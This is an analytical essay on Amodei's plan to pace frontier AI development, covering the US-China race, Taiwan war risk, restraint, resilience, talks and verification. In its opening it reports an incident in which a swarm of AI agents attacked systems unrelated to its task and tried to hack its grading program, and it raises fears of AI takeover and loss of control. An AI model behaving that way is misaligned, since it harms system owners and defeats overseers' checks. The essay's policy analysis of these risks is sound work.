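On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

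His reasons are that AI now does much of the work of building better AI and that progress has been much faster since about the summer. He also cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded it. The damage was small, but he fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

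Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers can usefully study today's models, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic has promised to do. Companies in democracies would then agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

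Others in the industry had already made a similar request. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity, through international coordination, to control the pace of AI research done by AI.

Amodei wants to slow AI development while preserving an American lead. Bauschard reports that Amodei's essay supports democracies slowing down on their own only by the size of their lead over Chinese projects. Amodei fears that if China took the lead, it could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones, and he wants to keep restrictions on the best chips and chipmaking tools.

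The present lead is too short to provide the extra year or two he wants. If the best Chinese models are three to nine months behind, American companies could work at half speed for six to 18 months before China caught up, which would gain them only three to nine months. Gaining a year or two would require a lead of that length. In its *2028* paper, Anthropic hopes to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Chip controls would widen the lead, and pacing development would then give companies more time to work on safety.

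This calculation may be too strict, because Chinese companies learn partly from American models. Suppose that a third of China's progress depends on American progress. If American companies worked at half speed for a year, China would make ten months of progress instead of twelve, while the United States would make six. A six-month American lead would then shrink to two months instead of disappearing.

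In November Amodei restated the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The essay calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes laws, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. It still supports coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

### Critics on both sides

Those who favour speed think that pacing would throw away an advantage. Leavy (2026) sides with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. This criticism would be strong against an open-ended American pause but is weaker against a plan to slow down only while the United States is ahead. But nobody can measure the lead exactly, so American companies could slow down too much before they noticed.

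Other critics think the plan trusts the companies too much. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's proposals for legislation in November answer part of this objection, since laws would bind Anthropic too.

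Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei never shows how a lead in AI models would produce military domination. Besides AI, drones require minerals, factories, energy and trained units. Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control and then assuming that Beijing would control Chinese AI. This second criticism is not quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI, and then considers what would happen if they kept it.

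His warning about Taiwan is stronger. He cites a March 2025 FP Analytics report, which said Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort if it believed American companies were nearing AGI. Pacing would delay that moment, but chip controls would widen the American lead that Beijing fears. Amodei's plan could therefore reduce the risk of losing control of AI but do little to reduce the risk of war.

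In the first Chinese response to the plan, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. If he is right, the second and third steps of the plan conflict, because the more firmly democracies protect their lead, the less reason China has to sign.

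### Comparing the harms

Speeding up could reduce one danger while increasing others, so the case for it depends on how they compare. Concern about China justifies faster development only if:

**fall in the chance of a Chinese lead × harm of that lead > added chance of war × harm of war + added chance of losing control × harm of losing control**

This leaves out the ordinary benefits of faster AI development, such as earlier medical discoveries, which might justify moving faster regardless of what China did. The chance of losing control of AI includes loss of control by any developer, Chinese or American.

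In this illustrative example, the harm of losing control of AI is 100, that of a lasting Chinese lead is 30 and that of a war over Taiwan is 20. If speeding up lowers the chance of a Chinese lead by 10 percentage points, but raises the chance of war by 1 point and the chance of losing control by 2 points, it prevents 3.0 units of expected harm and adds 2.2. Speeding up is therefore slightly better on these estimates. Each later row of the table changes only the estimates it names.

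| Estimates | Benefit | Cost from war | Cost from losing control | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimates | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | +0.8 |
| Chance of a Chinese lead falls by only 5 points | 1.5 | 0.2 | 2.0 | −0.7 |
| Harm of a Chinese lead is 20 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| Chance of losing control rises by 3 points | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 | −0.2 |
| Chance of war rises by 3 points | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 | +0.4 |
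| Chance of war rises by 3 points, and its harm is 100 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Chance of war falls by 1 point | 3.0 | −0.2 | 2.0 | +1.2 |
| Chance of losing control falls by 1 point | 3.0 | 0.2 | −1.0 | +3.8 |

Small changes in the estimates for a Chinese lead or for losing control reverse the answer. The estimate for war matters less, unless the war is likely to become nuclear. Under the initial harm estimates, faster development would have to raise the chance of war by more than 5 percentage points for war alone to change the answer.

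The last row is the best argument for speed. If Chinese developers are much more careless than American ones, getting ahead of them might make a loss of control less likely. But speed would also make American developers less careful and might push Chinese ones to hurry, so overall it could easily make a loss of control more likely.

Under the starting estimates, the risk of war cannot by itself justify faster AI development. If preventing a Chinese lead had no benefit, faster development would have to lower the chance of war by more than 10 percentage points to make up for the added risk of losing control of AI. At 2 percent a year, the chance of war over five years is only about 9.6 percent, so even eliminating it would not be enough. If war were as harmful as losing control of AI, faster development would have to remove about a fifth of the risk of war, and neither Kreps's argument nor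 the argument from deterrence gives much reason to expect that.

If chip controls have already reduced the chance of a Chinese lead to 5 percent, speeding up can lower it by at most 5 points, as in the second row, and is no longer justified. Anyone who argues for speed should therefore count only what it adds to the existing US advantage in compute. The controls also have drawbacks, including giving Beijing less reason to keep Taiwan's plants running.

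## Reducing the risk of war while the competition continues

Changing the pace of AI development is an indirect way to affect the risk of war. Governments can also try to make an attack less attractive while both countries go on competing.

Suppose that a country fears its rival will use AI to dominate it. It puts the chance of this at p, and domination would cost it D. An attack, whether on the rival's data centres or on the chip plants that supply them, costs c and has a chance q of removing the danger. Attacking is then better than waiting only if

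q × p × D > c.

For example, if D is 100, c is 20, p is 0.3 and q is 0.8, the left side is 24 and an attack is worthwhile. It would stop being worthwhile if p fell to 0.2 or q fell to 0.6. Governments can try to lower p by promising restraint and lower q by making their AI industries harder to cripple.

### Promises of restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) propose that the United States show it would not threaten the survival of other countries, even if AI gave it the power to do so. They doubt that AI will bring a decisive strategic advantage, but a government that expects a rival to gain one might still attack to prevent it. They think restraint would serve American interests, since a war with a near-equal would do the United States great harm even if it won.

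Several proposed measures need no new technology. A president could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The Pentagon could stop placing AI-derived weapons in programmes that it reports to only a few members of Congress. Congress could also require the president to consult it before a first strike, though it would have to word the law carefully. An unsuccessful 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and a strike by AI-run weapons might meet neither condition.

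Other measures are much more speculative. The United States could build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, or connect important military data centres to a switch that cuts their power if the United States strikes first. It could also place something valuable in escrow with a third party and lose it if it broke the promise. Patell and Guest suggest AI chips, which could be kept in a country outside American control while Americans used them remotely. They think Washington is very unlikely to accept such limits today.

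### Would Beijing believe the promises?

American promises of restraint face a severe commitment problem, because the United States would have to keep them after becoming far stronger. It also cannot show sincerity as governments often do, by making a sacrifice that an insincere government would avoid. An aggressive American government would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early war, because it could dominate China later, so it would make the same sacrifice to seem peaceful. In Patell and Guest's game-theory models, China learns nothing about American intentions from money the United States spends in advance.

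A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but it has to be at least as large as the gain from domination. Damage to America's reputation is probably far smaller than that gain. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, and other governments would have little leverage over a country that AI had made dominant.

An escrow could in theory be large enough, but a sum that seems huge today may be trivial to a country with a booming AI economy, and an American government strong enough to dominate China might take its chips back. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf also show that others can attack chips held abroad.

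The United States needs Taiwan's chips, and China could cut off the supply if the United States turned against it. This already gives China a rough guarantee of American restraint, but each new chip plant in Arizona weakens that guarantee.

Even if today's American government is sincere, a later one might not be. In the models, which assume that an attack always succeeds, China attacks if it puts the chance of such a change above c/D, which is 20 percent with the numbers above. The United States holds a presidential election every four years, so reassurance from one president is not enough.

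Restraint is more promising while Beijing is unsure about AI. To fear domination, Chinese leaders would have to believe that AI can give a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States would use that advantage against China. If they put these chances at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.75, their product, p, is 0.3. Reducing only the last to 0.5 lowers p to 0.2, which is enough to prevent an attack in the example. If they were already certain of the first two, the last would have to fall to 0.25.

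American promises would therefore do the most good if made before Chinese leaders become convinced that AI is decisive, and the public evidence suggests that they are not convinced yet. But acting early has a drawback, as Patell and Guest acknowledge, because new rules for AI-derived weapons might persuade a rival that such weapons are close.

The proposal also leaves out much of the dispute over Taiwan, because it covers only threats to a country's survival. China could go to war because it expected American AI to make Taiwan's separation permanent, even if it saw no threat to the mainland.

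### Making an attack less useful

Mazarr rejects the threats of sabotage behind mutual assured AI malfunction and proposes an alternative he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and would work together on dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so his plan centres on resilience. Companies and governments would disperse, conceal and defend data centres and keep spare capacity, so that an attacker could not expect quick success. They would also prepare power grids, computer networks and the public for AI-related disasters of any origin.

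At RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop a similar idea in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. In nuclear planning, to "ride out" an attack is to absorb it and still be able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller propose making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims neither to win the race to AGI nor to slow it down. Its great advantage over restraint is that the United States could carry it out alone, whether or not Beijing believed what Washington said.

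Spare capacity is expensive, however. A six-month reserve of the American share of Nvidia's output would be about 2.1 million chips, or $74 billion at an assumed $35,000 each, and the chips would soon be outdated. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience belongs at the core of a competitive national AI strategy. That argument may make the expense easier to defend to politicians who mainly want to beat China.

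Spreading data centres over 50 sites protects the chips already in them, but the supply of new chips would remain vulnerable because most would still come from Taiwan until chip plants and packaging facilities elsewhere are ready.

Making American AI more resilient could also alarm Beijing. If American AI could survive any attack while Chinese AI could not, Chinese leaders might fear that Washington felt free to act against them. American missile defences raise the same fear about nuclear weapons. The risk is smaller if both countries become more resilient, so the United States has some reason to welcome Chinese efforts to protect data centres, even though this would make Chinese AI harder to stop.

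### The AI talks of 2026

Talks could reduce the separate danger that one government mistakes an accident for an attack. American and Chinese officials met once on AI under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety at their Beijing summit in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

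In September, China's commerce ministry said China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported. Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

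The two leaders agreed on no limits for AI itself. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two sides even use different names for the technology in public. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua still wrote "artificial intelligence".

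On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before release (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Neither government appears to have published the results of the November round.

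The channel could help if, say, an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese naval network. An immediate warning from Washington would be more believable than a denial after China had found the intruder. But officials may hesitate to send a warning because they would be admitting fault and revealing a weakness. The two governments would need to agree in advance which incidents to report and who has to answer.

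Beijing may also stop talking when the incident channel is most needed. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. If Trump approves the delayed $14 billion arms package, China could suspend the AI talks too. Keeping the incident channel separate from trade and from the wider dialogue would give it a better chance of surviving a dispute.

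CNAS's study of AGI treats talks with Beijing as part of the competition. Chow quotes former officials who similarly argue that AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses. This argument may help sustain talks despite Washington's distrust of cooperation. But Chinese officials can read it too, and delegates will say less if they think the other side has come to gather intelligence.

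### Keeping people in charge of weapons

In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not legally binding and provides no means of checking compliance. Neither government appears to have renounced it.

Trump and Xi may have gone further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A nuclear strike would be a major military action, so the new understanding should cover everything in the old statement. But China's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It reports that Xi called for AI always to remain under human control, but it doesn't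 mention a military agreement. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

A promise to keep people in charge of major military decisions is easy to make but may change little, because no leader wants to let a machine decide to start a war. The promise would not cover a ship's automatic defences, which could fire the first shots in a crisis near Taiwan. It would also allow a person to approve a strike in two minutes on the advice of a faulty model. The promise would do more good if the two armed forces also agreed on how far apart to keep their ships and drones, and how quickly to explain an accidental attack.

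### What each side could check

An agreement to limit AI, such as the one Amodei hopes will follow his plan for pacing, would need much stronger verification than a promise to talk. According to Patell and Guest, each country would have to confirm both that the other's known AI systems were as described and that no powerful system existed in secret.

Large data centres are the easiest part to check. With cooling, 100,000 Nvidia H100s draw roughly 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use. Satellites can photograph the buildings, substations and cooling equipment that this requires. Inspectors on the ground could count the chips and compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's records.

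Ruling out a secret project is much harder. The same 100,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has written that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer operations than that. But 100,000 chips are only about 2 percent of China's estimated stock and 0.3 percent of America's. Chinese inspectors who lost track of 1 percent of American chips could miss three such runs at once. American inspectors would have fewer chips to find but worse records, since smuggled chips may make up a third of China's compute.

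Counting chips also doesn't show what they are being used for. Researchers have suggested that chips could keep logs of their work, and that inspectors could check the logs by repeating a sample of that work. Hardware that could enforce limits on a model's abilities may take several more years to develop, according to Patell and Guest. A model's behaviour is even harder to guarantee. Anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply undo its training to refuse dangerous requests, so an inspector would have to confirm that nobody had altered it since the last test. Inspecting buildings also wouldn't reveal whether a country had developed a better algorithm.

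Verification also conflicts with resilience. Mazarr wants to conceal and disperse AI facilities so that a rival cannot destroy them, but inspectors need to know where they are, and a rival could use that information to choose targets. Governments could reduce this conflict by inspecting a limited number of declared sites and keeping the exact locations of backup facilities secret, although this would make verification less certain.

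A first agreement could therefore cover things that are large and slow to change, such as the number of very big data centres, or require notice before the largest training runs. This might give leaders earlier warning and make a sudden panic less likely, though it would not prove that either country had stopped working on superintelligence. But if Kaplan is right that better algorithms have driven most of the recent progress, limits on hardware will cover less of what drives AI progress each year.

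### Assurances and defences over Taiwan

AI measures do not address Beijing's original reason for a war. Patell and Guest, drawing on the strategist Thomas Schelling, note that deterrence needs a believable threat if the other side attacks and a believable promise of restraint if it doesn't. For Taiwan, that means convincing Beijing both that an attack would fail and that it will not permanently lose the island by holding back.

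Washington could repeat that it does not support Taiwanese independence and would accept any settlement that Beijing and Taipei reached peacefully. Taipei could avoid changing Taiwan's formal status. Beijing could reduce its military exercises and drop any suggestion of a deadline for unification.

The earlier comparison between attacking and waiting shows why neither assurances nor defences are enough alone. Attacking is again worth 3 to Beijing. If the prospect of a large American lead in military AI has reduced the value of waiting to 2, Beijing attacks.

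| Illustrative policy | Value of attacking | Value of waiting | Beijing's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 3 | 2 | Attack |
| Assurances raise the value of waiting by 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 | Wait |
| Stronger defences cut the value of attacking by 2 | 1 | 2 | Wait |
| Same defences, but Beijing sees them as a step to permanent separation | 1 | 0.5 | Attack |
| Same defences with assurances | 1 | 3.5 | Wait |

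The fourth row shows the danger of arming Taiwan without reassuring Beijing. Some defences carry less of this risk. Sea mines, mobile missiles and small drones make a landing harder without giving Taiwan a new political status. Larger stocks of fuel and food would help Taiwan hold out in a blockade and keep the chip plants running longer.

Assurances about Taiwan are easier to check than promises about AI, because a treaty, a declaration of independence or a large military base is hard to hide. They are still hard to guarantee, since no American president can bind the next and Taiwan's voters can choose a new government. Many Taiwanese also doubt Beijing's word, having watched it restrict Hong Kong's freedoms after promising the city wide autonomy. Small steps that each side can reverse, such as fewer military exercises in return for fewer official visits, would limit what either loses if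 the other cheats.

The Shenzhen meeting produced a little of this. According to Xinhua, Trump said that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence", which stopped short of the outright opposition that Xi had requested in September. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Xinhua's English account quotes Xi as saying that the United States "should do the right thing" on Taiwan. Another translation included the word "keep", so Xinhua's version gives less reason to think that Beijing was content. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

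Taipei fears that Washington will reassure Beijing by sacrificing Taiwan's interests. Trump has already described arms for Taiwan as a "negotiating chip", and an assurance that deprived the island of weapons would make waiting more attractive to Beijing, but also make attacking more attractive. American officials could lower this risk by consulting Taipei first and keeping arms deliveries out of any bargain with Beijing.

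AI policy alone can remove only the risk that AI adds. In the earlier illustration, the yearly chance of an invasion is 2 percent without AI and 2.8 percent with it. Removing AI's whole contribution would lower the chance to 2 percent, while halving the political risk would lower it to 1.4 percent. AI policy would matter more if Chinese leaders came to see AGI as near and decisive. In the most alarming illustration, AI raises the chance to 6 percent. Removing its effect would then lower the chance to 2 percent, while halving the political risk would lower it to 3 percent.
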